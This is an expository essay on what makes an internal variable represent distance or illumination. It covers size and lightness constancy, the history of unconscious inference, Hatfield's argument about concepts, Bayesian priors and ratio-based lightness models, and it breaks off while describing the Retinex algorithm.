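# When an internal state of a computation represents a human concept

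## The question, and the two perceptual problems that raise it

In cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, a representation is a state inside a system that stands for something, such as the distance to a wall, the colour of a shirt or the fact that it is raining. Scientists explain much of perception by attributing such states to the perceiver. These attributions are hard to check because most of the evidence is behaviour, and the same behaviour usually fits several accounts of what goes on inside the perceiver.

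A system such as a person, or a camera connected to a computer, can judge the size of objects correctly. It gives the same size for a mug at one metre and at two, although the mug's image is half as wide at two metres. A theorist who knows some geometry will say that the system takes distance into account, and will probably add that it estimates the distance. A second system correctly sorts sheets of paper into white, grey and black in both sunshine and lamplight, and the theorist says that it estimates the illumination. Both descriptions may be true, but the correct answers alone do not show that anything inside either system represents distance or illumination. The question is what further facts would show it.

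### Variables, vehicles and contents

An internal variable is a quantity inside a system whose value can vary and can affect what happens next. Examples include the firing rate of a nerve cell, a number in a computer's memory, and the activity of one unit in an artificial neural network, a program built from many simple connected units whose connection strengths are set by training. Such networks are useful for studying the question because an experimenter can read and overwrite any of their internal variables. Nobody can do this with more than a small part of a living brain.

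Suppose a physiologist finds a cell that fires faster the farther away an object is. The claim that the firing rate represents distance goes further. Philosophers call the physical or computational state that does the representing the vehicle, and what it represents the content. Here the vehicle is the firing rate, and the content may be distance. Inspecting the vehicle does not reveal the content. For example, the height of a column of mercury represents temperature in a thermometer and air pressure in a barometer.

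A second pair of terms, proximal and distal, concerns what the content might be. Proximal properties are properties of the stimulation at the sense organ. In vision, these are the angle an object takes up at the eye and the amount of light that reaches the eye from it. Distal properties belong to things in the world, such as an object's size, its distance and the paint on its surface. The light falling on that surface is also distal, because it falls on the object and not on the eye. The physiologist's cell fires faster for farther objects, but farther objects usually cast smaller images, so the cell might equally well be tracking image size, which is a proximal property.

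The difference between describing what a system achieves and describing what it represents also matters. A coin sorter separates coins by value. Each coin rolls along a row of increasingly wide holes and drops through the first one it fits. "It sorts by value" is a correct and useful description of what the sorter achieves, but only diameter affects where a coin drops, and no part of the sorter represents money.

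Descriptions of vision often leave unclear whether they are about what vision achieves or what the visual system represents. For example, the vision scientists Maloney and Wandell wrote in 1986 that the task in seeing stable colours is "estimating the surface reflectance functions of objects in a scene". This could describe what vision achieves, or it could mean that the visual system contains estimates of a physical quantity. In *Perception as Unconscious Inference*, Hatfield (2001) considers the second reading and asks whether the visual system has the concepts that reading requires.

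### Size and distance

The visual angle of an object is the angle that it takes up at the eye. For an object of height S that faces the viewer at distance D, centred on the line of sight, the line of sight and half the object form a right-angled triangle with sides D and S/2. If the whole visual angle is θ, then S/2 = D tan(θ/2), and so

S = 2D tan(θ/2).

A mug 10 centimetres tall and one metre away takes up the same visual angle, θ, as a child one metre tall and ten metres away. For the mug, tan(θ/2) is 0.05 divided by 1, and for the child it is 0.5 divided by 10. Both equal 0.05, so θ is about 5.7 degrees. A hill 100 metres high and a kilometre away also takes up this angle. The angle determines the ratio of size to distance, but not the size or the distance itself. If a viewer had the right angle for the child but took her to be five metres away, the formula would give the child's height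 as half a metre.

People seldom make mistakes of that kind in ordinary surroundings. When the mug moves from one metre away to two, its visual angle falls from 5.7 degrees to 2.9, but it does not look half the size. Twentieth-century psychologists named this stability size constancy. In general, a constancy means seeing a property as stable while the stimulation it causes changes.

The formula gives the correct size. It is a fact about triangles, and it holds for any system that judges size correctly, however the system arrives at its judgment.

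### Surface shade and illumination

The amount of light that a surface sends to the eye is its luminance, L. It depends on the illumination, I, which is the light falling on the surface, and on the reflectance, R, which is the share of that light that the surface sends back:

L = I × R.

(With illumination in lux and luminance in candelas per square metre, a matt surface brings in a constant factor of 1/π. It drops out of every comparison, and the units below absorb it.)

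Suppose white paper reflects 80 per cent of the light that falls on it and black paper reflects 4 per cent. The white paper in a dim corner, where the illumination is 50 units, has a luminance of 50 × 0.80 = 40. The black paper by a bright window, where the illumination is 1,000 units, has a luminance of 1,000 × 0.04 = 40. Grey paper with a reflectance of 0.40 under 100 units also has a luminance of 40. The eye could not distinguish the three papers by luminance alone.

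Yet a page of print looks like black letters on white paper both in the corner and at the window. The paper's luminance rises from 40 in the corner to 800 at the window. The ink's luminance at the window is 40, the same as the paper's was in the corner, but the ink still looks black. Lightness is the perceived shade of a surface on the scale from black to white, and its stability under changing illumination is called lightness constancy.

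Colour constancy is the same phenomenon extended to wavelength. A blue shirt still looks blue, within limits, when its wearer comes indoors, even though the light it sends to the eye has a different mixture of wavelengths. Daylight and lamplight differ in this mixture as well as in strength, and surfaces reflect some wavelengths more than others, so the equation has to hold at each wavelength. Hatfield states it in this form, with R as the surface's spectral reflectance distribution, the percentage of light it reflects at each wavelength. Recovering R from L requires additional information or assumptions about the scene, because infinitely many pairs of I and R could produce the same L.

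This ambiguity is common in real scenes. Cavanagh (2025) notes in *Unconscious Inference* that a dark area may be a shadow or a dark surface in full light, and that a light area may be a lamp, the reflection of a lamp or a well-lit white surface. One of his illustrations shows a man with the shadow of a hammer on his trousers. Viewers see a stain because they fail to connect the dark patch with the hammer that casts it. The same light would reach their eyes if they saw a shadow, and the two perceptions differ only in how much of the darkness viewers attribute to the cloth.

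Lightness constancy can also break down completely. In the Gelb effect, a spotlight illuminates only a black disc hanging in a dark room, and the disc looks white. If someone moves a piece of white paper into the beam, the disc looks black. When the paper is removed, the disc looks white again, even though the observer now knows it is black. One possible explanation is that the observer underestimates the light on the disc until the paper reveals it. Another, which doesn't involve illumination, is that the disc looks white when it is the brightest thing in view and black when the paper is brighter.

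Size and shade pose the same kind of problem. The eye receives a quantity that depends on two properties of the scene, the perceiver gets one of them right, and a theorist finds it natural to suppose that the perceiver has an estimate of the other.

### Unnoticed judgement, from Ptolemy to Helmholtz

The supposition is very old. Euclid equated an object's apparent size with its visual angle. Ptolemy disagreed in his *Optics*, which dates from about the year 160. Hatfield's history of the subject, the main source for what follows, describes a diagram used in the surviving versions, in which two objects at different distances fill the same angle at one eye. Ptolemy argued that the two do not look equal when the difference in distance is detectable, and that each appears at its real size if the viewer apprehends the distances accurately. He believed that the eye sends visual rays into the air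 and feels their length, so he needed almost nothing more to explain how we perceive distance. He assigned the task of combining distance with angle to a "governing faculty", about which he wrote little.

Alhazen (Ibn al-Haytham), writing around 1030, held that light enters the eye from outside, and he gave judgement a much larger role in vision. He thought that sight alone takes in only light, colour and the directions they come from, and that a faculty of judgement supplies the rest. This faculty infers an object's size from its visual angle and information about its distance, and practice has made the inference so fast and habitual that nobody notices it. He also had a theory of how we perceive distance, based on carefully described experiments. *Ibn al-Haytham's ground theory of distance perception* (Sedgwick, 2022) suggests that this theory may be the first of its kind that is essentially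 modern.

Alhazen took the word "inference" literally and claimed that perceptual judgements are equivalent to syllogisms, arguments that apply a general premise to a particular case. Syllogisms consist of sentences and seeing does not, but he argued that everyday reasoning often does without sentences too. If someone exclaims at how effective a sword is, a listener understands at once that it is sharp. She relies on the general premise that every effective sword is sharp, but does not put it into words or set the steps in order. Alhazen also gave an early description of colour constancy. In his account, the light and the colour of an object arrive at the eye "mingled", and the viewer separates them by judgement, using experience of how lights vary.

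The judgemental account of size became standard doctrine, and Descartes repeated it in the seventeenth century. Berkeley rejected it in 1709, objecting that nobody is aware of the lines and angles from which the perceiver is supposed to reason. He held that certain visual cues and feelings in the eye muscles have regularly occurred together with certain distances known by touch, so the mind has come to associate them out of habit, without reasoning.

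Hermann von Helmholtz, the German physicist and physiologist whose complete *Handbook of Physiological Optics* appeared in 1867, drew on both traditions. In his 1878 address *The Facts of Perception*, he described our sensations as "signs, not images" of their causes. Unlike a portrait, a sign need not resemble what it stands for, as long as the same object under the same conditions always produces the same sign. A perceiver has to learn what the signs mean, much as a child learns the words of its native language. An adult understands those words at once, without remembering the examples from which they were learned.

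Helmholtz called the connections of ideas at work in such cases unconscious inferences, and he compared them to a syllogism. The major premise is a rule learned from many past sense impressions that the perceiver has since forgotten. The minor premise is a new sense impression. Suppose that light on the right side of the retina has always come from objects on the left. When light now falls on the right side, the perceiver sees something on the left. No conscious inference takes place, Helmholtz wrote in the *Handbook*, yet "the essential and original office of an inference has been performed". This happens through association. By 1878 he had stopped using the phrase "unconscious inference", because Schopenhauer and his followers used it for an idea that he thought obscure and unjustified, but he kept the theory.

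The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hermann von Helmholtz* quotes one of his examples, about touch. If you press two fingertips on a table with a grain of sand under each, you take there to be two grains. If you put the two fingers together with one grain between them, you take there to be one, though the sensations in the two nerves may be the same as before. The conclusions differ because you are aware of where your fingers are. As with the mug and the child, what you conclude depends on something besides the stimulation.

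Helmholtz and the physiologist Ewald Hering argued for years over whether people learn to see in depth, as Helmholtz thought, or have an inborn disposition that matures. The answer would not settle whether an internal state represents distance, since either kind of mechanism could work with or without such a state.

The theory still has defenders. Cavanagh defines unconscious inferences as rapid choices by which the visual system organises its input into a coherent scene. He says they happen within a tenth to a third of a second, before the viewer is aware of anything, but grants that very little is known about how they operate. The psychologist James Gibson denied that such inferences occur. He held that the information in a scene is rich enough to specify what is there without inference or internal representation. Cavanagh replies that nobody has given a compelling account of how a brain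 would do this, and that many images have more than one interpretation, so something must choose between them. This reply supports the need for a choice, but it doesn't establish whether distance or illumination plays a part in making it.

### The conditions

Whether an internal variable represents distance depends on facts about that variable and the system around it. There are five candidate conditions for representation, and a variable may meet some but not others.

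1. The variable carries information about distance: its value changes with distance, so that somebody who could read it would learn how far away the object is.
2. The system uses the variable, so that altering its value alters the judgement of size as a change in distance should.
3. The one variable serves many uses, for instance reaching and walking as well as judging size.
4. The variable can be wrong about distance in particular, which is different from being right about some other property that usually goes with distance.
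5. The state works as a concept works. A concept is a representation that can be combined with others in thought and inference, and a state can track distance closely without being one.

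## Whether the visual system has the concepts that theories of vision give it

If people literally infer how big an object is, something has to be able to grasp the premises of that inference. The premises might be the object's visual angle, its distance and a rule relating both to size. Hatfield asks whether anything in the visual system could grasp them, a question he calls the sophisticated content problem. He also asks what machinery would carry out such inferences, and how a conclusion could become an experience of seeing something.

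### Hatfield's argument

His main example is Maloney and Wandell's 1986 model of colour constancy. Specifying a surface's reflectance function, its reflectance at every wavelength, could take any number of measurements, and so could specifying the light that falls on it. The eye has three types of colour-sensitive cell, called cones, so it gets only three numbers from each surface. Maloney and Wandell made the problem manageable by assuming that natural surfaces and lights vary in only a few ways. On this assumption, the reflectance functions of many natural surfaces are close to weighted sums of a few fixed curves, called basis functions, and so are the spectra of natural lights. Suppose two curves are enough for surfaces and three for lights. Then, with λ for wavelength,

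R(λ) = a₁R₁(λ) + a₂R₂(λ)

I(λ) = b₁I₁(λ) + b₂I₂(λ) + b₃I₃(λ).

The curves stay the same from scene to scene, and only the weights a and b change. Ten surfaces under one light give the eye thirty numbers, from which it must find twenty-three weights, two for each surface and three for the light. Doubling the light and halving every reflectance would leave the thirty numbers unchanged, so the overall level of the light remains ambiguous. Apart from that, the assumption lets a system approximately solve a problem that could not otherwise be solved.

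Hatfield's argument against taking their talk of estimation literally has four steps.

1. If vision infers a surface's reflectance, the premises and conclusion of the inference are real states of the perceiver, and not only lines in a theorist's derivation.
2. Whatever draws the inference must be able to express those premises and that conclusion. A conclusion about a reflectance function therefore requires the concept of a reflectance function.
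3. Human beings acquired that concept after Newton. They had trichromatic vision, which depends on the three types of cone, hundreds of thousands of years earlier. The processes behind colour vision must have worked without the concept.
4. These processes could not have picked up the concept since then, because they are encapsulated: they cannot draw on what the rest of the mind knows.

Hatfield concludes that the colour system does not represent reflectance functions conceptually, even in a physicist who studies them.

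The evidence for encapsulation comes mostly from illusions that persist after the viewer knows about them. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal after the viewer has measured them. Descartes similarly observed that a straight stick half under water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. Such cases show that some knowledge does not affect perception, though they leave open whether other knowledge does. The argument requires only the weaker claim that learning physics does not give colour vision new concepts.

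The second step is easier to dispute, because a process may not need a concept to arrive at the right answer. Hatfield agrees that it need not, but replies that a process without concepts isn't an inference. He gives the example of a computer keyboard, which turns pressure on a key into a symbol, and into a different symbol if the shift key is down. Somebody could write this out as an argument: if A and shift are both down, the symbol is a capital A; they are both down; so the symbol is a capital A. But the keyboard does not infer anything, because nothing in it is sensitive to what the symbols mean.

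On Hatfield's view, having a concept means having it connected with other concepts. A person who has the concept of illumination can connect it with lamps, shadows and surfaces, and can draw conclusions about one from beliefs about another. The keyboard has no such connections. Hatfield does not say how many connections are enough, and many biological systems fall between a keyboard and a physicist. The vision scientist Horace Barlow thought that information processing in bacteria and in people lies on one continuum, with no dividing line. Hatfield finds this idea interesting but objects that, without further defence, it counts every transformation of information as thought.

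### Where the content could come from

Alhazen believed that the faculty that judges in perception is the same one that judges in everyday life, so all of a person's concepts are available for seeing. This works well enough for distance, which everybody has some concept of. It doesn't explain how vision could use the concept of a reflectance function in people who lack that concept, as Alhazen himself did. He also had no obvious way to explain why knowing about an illusion doesn't remove it.

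Descartes had such an explanation. He too held that a single intellect makes all our judgements, but he thought that we form our perceptual judgements in infancy and that they become fixed habits. An adult who learns the correct physics of colour cannot revise them, so their content in effect remains a child's even as the rest of the intellect matures. This is close to encapsulation, although Descartes did not posit a separate perceptual faculty.

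Berkeley explained how people see distance without giving them geometric concepts. He objected that people are not conscious of the lines and angles in the geometric account, and pointed out that most people have no notion of them. He proposed instead that people associate distance with cues such as the faintness of an object or the number of things in between, and they do not need to understand why the cues are related to distance.

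Berkeley's appeal to what we are conscious of seems to count against his own theory too, since nobody notices these associations either. Hatfield suggests that Berkeley could be defended by distinguishing two kinds of habit. People pick up some habits, such as a way of walking, without ever noticing, but they have to pay attention to a new intellectual task before it becomes automatic. Unnoticed geometry would be an intellectual habit, and nobody remembers practising it. This is a reasonable objection to the view that we learn the geometry, but it doesn't apply to an inborn mechanism, which would require no practice.

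Helmholtz wanted to keep the idea that vision involves inference but drop the geometry. He started from sensations that differ in hue, intensity and "local sign", a quality that marks which nerve fibre a sensation comes from and at first has no spatial meaning. Through movement and touch, people come to associate these signs with places. Helmholtz thought that the resulting inferences differ only superficially from a logician's, in using sensations and remembered images instead of words. His perceiver needs no concept of an angle or a wavelength. But images are poorly suited to serve as premises, because they are ambiguous. As Fodor observed, a picture of a man on a slope, facing uphill, could show him walking up or walking backwards down. Something has to determine which of these the picture is used to mean, and Helmholtz could appeal only to more associations.

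In the late twentieth century, the psychologist Irvin Rock and the philosopher Jerry Fodor returned to the idea that vision uses language-like inference, but with a small vocabulary. Rock proposed that the visual system has its own unconscious descriptions and rules, separate from those of conscious thought. Suppose a line leans 20 degrees clockwise relative to the viewer's head, and the head leans 20 degrees anticlockwise. On Rock's account, the visual system infers from these two angles that the line is upright. This inference needs terms for lines, directions and angles, but none for physics. Fodor compared the brain's inner language to the machine language that a computer uses without learning it. He attributed perception to modules, which are insulated subsystems whose outputs are conceptually "shallow".

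Hatfield considers these modest vocabularies much more plausible than a concept of reflectance, but they make for less economical theories than the older ones. Alhazen could explain perception with a power of judgement that people must have anyway, whereas Rock and Fodor have to posit a second set of concepts and rules and explain how vision came to have them.

The concepts required may also not be modest. Ludwig and Munroe (2020), in *Unconscious Inference Theories of Cognitive Achievement*, consider a size inference that uses Emmert's law, which states that perceived size is proportional to perceived distance times visual angle (the angle at the eye). They say it would require concepts including angle, distance, size, space, equivalence and mathematical product. Hatfield's historical argument affects these unequally. Children who know no optics can think about distance, so it would not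 be very surprising if the visual system had a concept of it. But most people never think about visual angle, just as they never think about reflectance. A size inference of Rock's kind would therefore have an everyday premise about distance and a technical one about visual angle.

Hatfield's own proposal requires no vocabulary. If a perceiver in normal surroundings sees a certain hue only when a surface has a certain reflectance, the experience carries information about that reflectance, even if the perceiver has never heard of reflectance. "Information" here means a statistical dependence, in a sense that Fred Dretske had developed and kept separate from conceptual meaning. A neural network could then perform calculations like Maloney and Wandell's, with connection strengths that made its activity conform to a rule not written anywhere in the network. On this reading, Maloney and Wandell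 may be right about how colour vision works, but "estimates" is a metaphor.

### Representing reflectance, and representing it as reflectance

A child with no concept of hydrogen can still ask for water, and so represent the substance that chemists call H₂O without representing it as H₂O. Similarly, an internal state could represent the property that physicists call reflectance without representing it as the percentage of light reflected at each wavelength. When Maloney and Wandell write about estimates of reflectance functions, "reflectance function" may be their own term for what the state represents. In the example with two curves, the state itself would be just a pair of weights.

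The philosopher Michael Tye, whose work Hatfield discusses, holds a view of this kind. According to Tye, a blue surface has a physical property, namely a spectral reflectance within a certain class. To see the surface as blue is to have a nonconceptual representation of that property, which the perceiver can then bring under concepts. The perceiver needs no knowledge of spectra. Hatfield accepts that perceptual experience may supply thought with something to work on, as Tye describes. But he objects that, even if such a representation exists, Tye has not explained why having it should amount to an experience of blue.

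Given this distinction, the argument about Newton shows only that people who lived before the concept of a spectral reflectance function was developed did not represent anything as one. They may still have had internal states that represented reflectance or illumination.

Hatfield could accept this and still deny that the visual system infers. He holds that inference and estimation operate on knowledge that the system encodes conceptually, so a nonconceptual state cannot be a premise. A theorist who relies on nonconceptual content to answer him must either reject the requirement that premises be conceptual or give up the claim that perception is literally inference. Whether that requirement is correct depends on what an inference is.

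### Whether vision infers

Kiefer (2017), in *Literal Perceptual Inference*, defends the literal claim using the philosopher Gilbert Harman's account of inference. Harman describes inference as a change in a whole body of beliefs that makes them fit together and explain more while altering as little as possible, not as a series of steps through a syllogism, as people often picture it. For example, a person who believes that P, and that if P then Q, may discover that Q is false. She can reason her way to giving up one of her earlier beliefs, but no single syllogism determines which. Kiefer extends this account to sensory representations and argues that certain computer models of perception, including some of Geoffrey Hinton's neural networks, carry out the kind of process Harman describes.

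One objection is that this makes bad reasoning impossible, because anything that fails to improve the fit would not count as inference. Kiefer replies that people who seem irrational are often reasoning well about a problem they have misrepresented. For example, someone who ignores how rare a disease is when interpreting a positive test may be calculating correctly from the mistaken assumption that the disease and its absence were equally likely before the test.

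If Kiefer is right, Helmholtz could justifiably combine inference with association, since Kiefer denies that the structure of the representations can always distinguish them. Kiefer also denies that perceptual inference is confined to a module. That would remove the last step of Hatfield's argument, but not the historical step, that colour vision is older than the concept of reflectance. Explaining what makes a process an inference also does not establish what its premises are about. A network could fit Harman's description by adjusting states that concern only the light reaching the eye.

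Ludwig and Munroe reach the opposite conclusion, on conceptual grounds. They start from the commonly held view that inferring differs from merely passing from one thought to another because the thinker takes her premises to support her conclusion and draws it for that reason. They argue that the thinker in unconscious perception cannot be the person, because the supposed premises are inaccessible to her and she may lack the concepts in them. It would have to be a smaller agent inside her, with its own beliefs and goals. But there is no more reason to attribute goals to a part of the visual system than to the lungs. Such a part also lacks the general competence that having a concept requires, since it is supposed to use the concept for only one task.

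They see the attribution as a projection. A vision scientist knows how she would work out an object's size from an image, and she imagines the visual system doing the same, "like a vision scientist with tunnel vision". They add that an inner reasoner would be a poor explanation anyway. If its reasoning depends on further reasoners, the explanation never ends, and if its reasoning can be explained mechanically, a mechanical explanation might have worked for the whole person.

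That last argument seems too quick. Explaining a calculator's long division by its subtractions is informative, even though transistors carry out the subtractions, and a theory of vision could be informative in the same way. Ludwig and Munroe allow something similar when they suggest calling a process "ratiomorphic" if its causal structure matches the structure of a piece of reasoning and it produces useful perceptions. A theorist can then use the reasoning to find the mechanism, without claiming that the intermediate steps mean anything to the system. Ludwig and Munroe relate this to the philosopher Frances Egan's idea of describing a mechanism by the mathematical function it computes.

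Hatfield explicitly declines to argue this way. Responding to an earlier paper by Ludwig, he writes that psychologists may attribute cognitive states to parts of a person if the theory warrants it, and that the first two problems he himself raises are about empirical plausibility. On his view, finding states with the right connections to one another could in principle show that the visual system makes inferences, whereas Ludwig and Munroe hold that a discovery about the visual system could show this only if it revealed an agent.

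### Whether an assumption has to be represented

Much recent work on vision uses Bayesian models, which describe perception as weighing hypotheses by their probability. A standard example is a drawing of a disc shaded from bright at the top to dark at the bottom. Most people see a bump, though a hollow lit from below could produce the same shading. When the drawing is turned upside down, people usually see a hollow. The Bayesian explanation is that the visual system assumes light comes from above.

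Let B be the hypothesis of a bump with light from above, and H the hypothesis of a hollow with light from below. By Bayes' theorem,

P(B | image) / P(H | image) = [P(image | B) / P(image | H)] × [P(B) / P(H)].

The first ratio on the right compares how well each hypothesis predicts the image, and is 1 here because both predict it equally well. The second compares their prior probabilities, or priors, the probabilities before the image arrives. If B is four times as probable as H beforehand, it is still four times as probable afterwards, and the viewer sees a bump.

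Stone, Kerrigan and Porrill (2009), in *Where is the light?*, developed a statistical method for estimating the whole prior, the weight a person gives to each possible direction of light. They found that each observer had a distinct distribution, with some weight on every direction and a peak above and to the left. These results show that observers lean towards certain interpretations, and how strongly. A list of directions and weights in the observer's head would produce that pattern, but something much simpler might too.

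Two devices that classify shaded discs as bumps or hollows could give the same answers in different ways. One stores the number 4, retrieves it for each image and multiplies by it. The other has a detector for discs that are bright at the top, with a strong connection to a unit that signals "bump" and a weak one to a unit that signals "hollow". Nothing in the second device takes one value for light from above and another for light from below. Past events fixed the strengths of its connections, which on any given occasion are part of how the device works.

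Orlandi (2015), in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception*, argues that the priors in human vision are like the second device. Orlandi calls them biases, which are features, such as a connection between two groups of nerve cells, that incline the brain towards certain transitions without representing anything. On Orlandi's account, a representation guides action, can misrepresent, and is partly independent of what is currently affecting the senses. The finished percept meets these conditions, since a viewer can see a bump where there is only flat paper. The priors do not meet the conditions or serve as premises, and Orlandi compares them to valves.

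Orlandi also points out that priors do not appear in conscious thought or guide other activities, and that reasoning does not change them, although exposure to different surroundings can. These two observations are weaker evidence, because they would be equally true of the rules in Rock's or Fodor's insulated systems, which are representations by definition. But they do make it less likely that a prior is a concept, available for thought in general.

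Orlandi also argues that the image itself explains most of what is usually credited to priors. Countless scenes could have produced the shaded disc, yet vision considers only bumps and hollows, and an assumption about light is too general to narrow the field that far. Orlandi's explanation is that in our world such images usually come from bumps or hollows, and that if the image can reduce the possibilities to two, it can reduce them to one. The philosopher Michael Rescorla objected that an explanation may leave its starting points unexplained, as a physicist can explain a planet's acceleration by the force on it without explaining the force. Orlandi replied that starting with only two hypotheses presupposes a solution to the very problem at issue. That reply is fair, but the final step from two hypotheses to one remains doubtful. The bump and the hollow produce the same image, so it can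 lead a viewer to see the bump only if past experience or evolution has shaped the viewer to respond that way. Orlandi agrees that something has shaped the viewer, so the disagreement is about whether the result is a piece of knowledge or a bias.

Rescorla (2024), in *Bayesian Models of the Mind*, defends the more realistic reading. He argues that when a Bayesian model explains a mental phenomenon well, we have good reason to believe that it at least approximately describes actual mental states and processes. Those states include credences, or degrees of belief, which are representational because each is a degree of belief in some hypothesis about how things are. The sophisticated content problem is less serious for his view than for Rock's, because in the standard mathematics probabilities attach to sets of possible outcomes and not to sentences. A system could therefore assign a probability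 to a range of light directions without having a language that can express "the light comes from above".

Like most Bayesians, Rescorla treats credence, or degree of belief, as a basic notion and does not try to explain it in other terms. This is reasonable when the subject is a person betting on a horse, because everyone already agrees that people have beliefs. But whether the visual system has credences is the point in dispute. Orlandi notes that scientists have also given a Bayesian model of cells in the retinas of salamanders and rabbits, and it is hard to believe that those cells have degrees of belief. A successful model is some evidence for an internal structure that matches it, but is not enough to show that the structure represents anything.

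The philosopher Jakob Hohwy put a different objection to Orlandi in an online discussion of the paper. He wrote that a mere bias is unprincipled, whereas a Bayesian bias has a strength that reflects the evidence so far and gives way to the incoming signal in proportion to the signal's precision. If the shading in a picture becomes blurred, for example, a Bayesian viewer should rely more on the prior, while a viewer with a fixed bias should not. If people do adjust in this way, some internal variable must vary with the reliability of the image. But this would not show that anything in them represents where the light usually comes from.

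The vision scientists Maloney and Mamassian suggest a more direct criterion. In a passage that Orlandi quotes, they define a Bayesian observer as having separate representations of the prior, the likelihood (how well each hypothesis predicts the image) and the gains from different responses. Such an observer could replace one of these and keep the others. If the gains changed, she could combine the new ones with the old prior at once, while an observer who had learned only which response goes with which image would have to start again. Adapting at once would be evidence that an observer isn't using a simple table of responses. It would not refute Orlandi completely, since a valve is also a separate part that goes on working when its surroundings change.

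It is also difficult to find where the brain keeps a prior. Researchers recently disagreed about neural tuning, which is how strongly nerve cells respond to different values of a property. Wolf and Rademaker argued in 2024 that "model mimicry" limits what researchers can conclude about tuning from their data and can lead them to infer priors that are unlikely to be real. Rideaux, Bays and Harrison (2025) responded in *Reply to: "Model mimicry limits conclusions about neural tuning and can mistakenly imply unlikely priors"*. They defended their original study and added recordings of the magnetic fields produced by brain activity, which they say support its conclusions. Even if they are right about the tuning, Rescorla could regard it as how the brain stores a credence, and Orlandi could regard it as a bias in the wiring.

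## How a computation can succeed without distance or illumination

### The two lightness procedures

Two devices can give the same answer for every picture of a bump or a hollow even though only one stores a number for how often light comes from above. They can also give the same answers when only one stores a quantity that changes from scene to scene, such as illumination. Two short procedures for judging surface shade illustrate this.

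Suppose a white surface with a reflectance of 0.9 and a dark grey one with a reflectance of 0.3 are each lit by 100 units of light. Their luminances are 90 and 30. A computer must find the reflectances from these two luminances alone.

Procedure A divides the highest luminance by 0.9, the reflectance of a white surface, and then divides each luminance by the result. For the grey surface,

90 / 0.9 = 100

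30 / 100 = 0.3.

Procedure B divides each luminance by the highest one and multiplies the ratio by 0.9:

30 / 90 = 1/3

0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3.

A programmer would naturally label A's intermediate value "illumination", and 100 is indeed the illumination. B never produces that number. Under 1,000 units of light the luminances are 900 and 300, A's intermediate value is 1,000, and both procedures still return 0.3. They have to agree, because for any luminance L and highest luminance Lmax,

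L / (Lmax / 0.9) = 0.9 × (L / Lmax).

They also make the same mistakes. If a mid-grey surface with a reflectance of 0.45 replaces the white one, the luminances under an illumination of 100 units are 45 and 30. A divides 45 by 0.9 to get 50 and returns 30 / 50 = 0.6 for the darker surface. B returns 0.9 × 30 / 45, which is also 0.6. The correct answer is still 0.3. With only one surface in view, both procedures return 0.9 whatever its real shade, much as the lone black disc in the Gelb effect looks white. The outputs give no reason to describe the two errors differently, for example by saying that A underestimated the light by half and B mistook a grey surface for a white one.

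One reason to call A's intermediate value an estimate of illumination is that it rises and falls with the illumination as long as the brightest surface stays the same, and is exactly right if that surface is white. But it is always the highest luminance divided by 0.9, so it follows the highest luminance even more closely than it follows the light. B also has to find the highest luminance, and its 90 differs from A's 100 only by a constant factor. If rising and falling with the light were enough, B would also contain an estimate of illumination, in different units. If it is not enough, A's value needs something more than the programmer's label to count as one. It might matter whether another part of the program uses the value, for example to decide when to switch on a lamp, or whether the 50 was a false value for the light or a true one for the brightest patch. The later conditions take up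 these possibilities.

Behaviour can at least show which feature of the image a system relies on. Helmholtz held that vision takes the illumination into account but hardly explained how. Gilchrist and Soranzo (2019), in *What is the relationship between lightness and perceived illumination*, trace his one suggestion, that vision uses the average luminance, to some remarks on colour. A procedure of that kind could assume that the surfaces in a scene have an average reflectance of 0.6. For the white and dark grey surfaces, it would divide the average luminance, 60, by 0.6 and get an illumination of 100, as A does. Without the white surface, it would divide 37.5 by 0.6, get 62.5, and return a reflectance of 0.48 for the darker surface, where A and B return 0.6. An experimenter could therefore tell a system that uses the average from one that uses the maximum. But the averaging rule also has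 a version that only compares luminances, and the experimenter could not tell it from the version that calculates the illumination.

### Wallach's ratios

In 1948 the psychologist Hans Wallach published experiments that seemed to make illumination unnecessary for explaining lightness. Jacobsen and Gilchrist (1988) recount in *The ratio principle holds over a million-to-one range of illumination* that he surrounded a disc of light with a ring of light, and could make the disc look any shade from white to black by changing only the ring. He then put two of these displays on opposite sides of a darkened room and asked observers to adjust one disc until it matched the other. They set it so that the ratio of disc luminance to ring luminance was almost the same in both displays, even when this required up to eight times the luminance of the disc they were matching. For example, if the first disc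 and ring have luminances of 40 and 80, and the second ring has a luminance of 640, observers set the second disc close to 320.

The rule needs a disc luminance, a ring luminance and their ratio. It has no term for illumination, and Wallach later wrote that the perception of illumination "is not relevant to the issue of constancy".

Dorothea Jameson and Leo Hurvich challenged the rule in 1961. They varied the light on a pattern of squares over a twelvefold range and reported that, as the light increased, pale squares looked paler and dark ones looked darker. A rule based only on ratios predicts no change in either. Jacobsen and Gilchrist repeated the experiment with five papers, with reflectances from 90 to 3 per cent, and increased the light about a millionfold. Their observers matched each paper by adjusting a small patch on a bright white wall. In one condition, the luminance that matched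 the white paper less than doubled over the whole range, and the luminance that matched the black paper rose about fourfold. Both changes are tiny compared with the increase in light, and the black paper never looked blacker in stronger light. The study had only nine observers, three in each condition, but Jacobsen and Gilchrist cite several other studies that also failed to find the darkening.

The same observers also matched the papers for brightness, meaning how much light seemed to come from them. These matches roughly followed luminance and showed almost no constancy. The observers therefore still had information about the absolute amount of light, although the ratio rule does not use it.

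The rule has two serious gaps. A ratio of one half could come from a mid-grey disc on white or a nearly black disc on dark grey, so something else has to determine the disc's shade. The rule also treats every luminance edge as an edge between surfaces. If a shadow covers half of a white sheet and cuts the light there to a tenth, the two halves have a luminance ratio of ten to one, and under the rule the shaded half should look almost black.

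Comparing a surface only with its immediate surroundings creates another difficulty. Olkkonen and Ekroll (2016) note in *Color Constancy and Contextual Effects on Color Appearance* that an object moving across a multicoloured background hardly seems to change colour, although its ratio to its neighbours keeps changing.

### Retinex

Edwin Land extended the comparison of luminances across whole scenes. In the 1960s he coined the word "retinex" from "retina" and "cortex". *Retinex at 50* (2017) describes a demonstration in which he set up two identical displays of coloured papers, each lit by its own projectors of long-, middle- and short-wave light. He adjusted the projectors until a green paper in one display and a red paper in the other sent the same light to the eye, but observers still saw green and red. Land proposed that vision calculates lightness separately in each waveband, and that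 a surface's colour depends on its three lightnesses.

In 1971 he and John McCann published an algorithm for calculating each scale. It follows many paths across the image and does five things.

1. At each point it divides the luminance by the luminance at the previous point.
2. If the ratio is very close to 1, it replaces it with 1. This is the threshold.
3. It multiplies together all the ratios so far, starting from 1.
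4. If the product rises above 1, it puts it back to 1. This is the reset.
5. It averages the results that different paths give for the same point.

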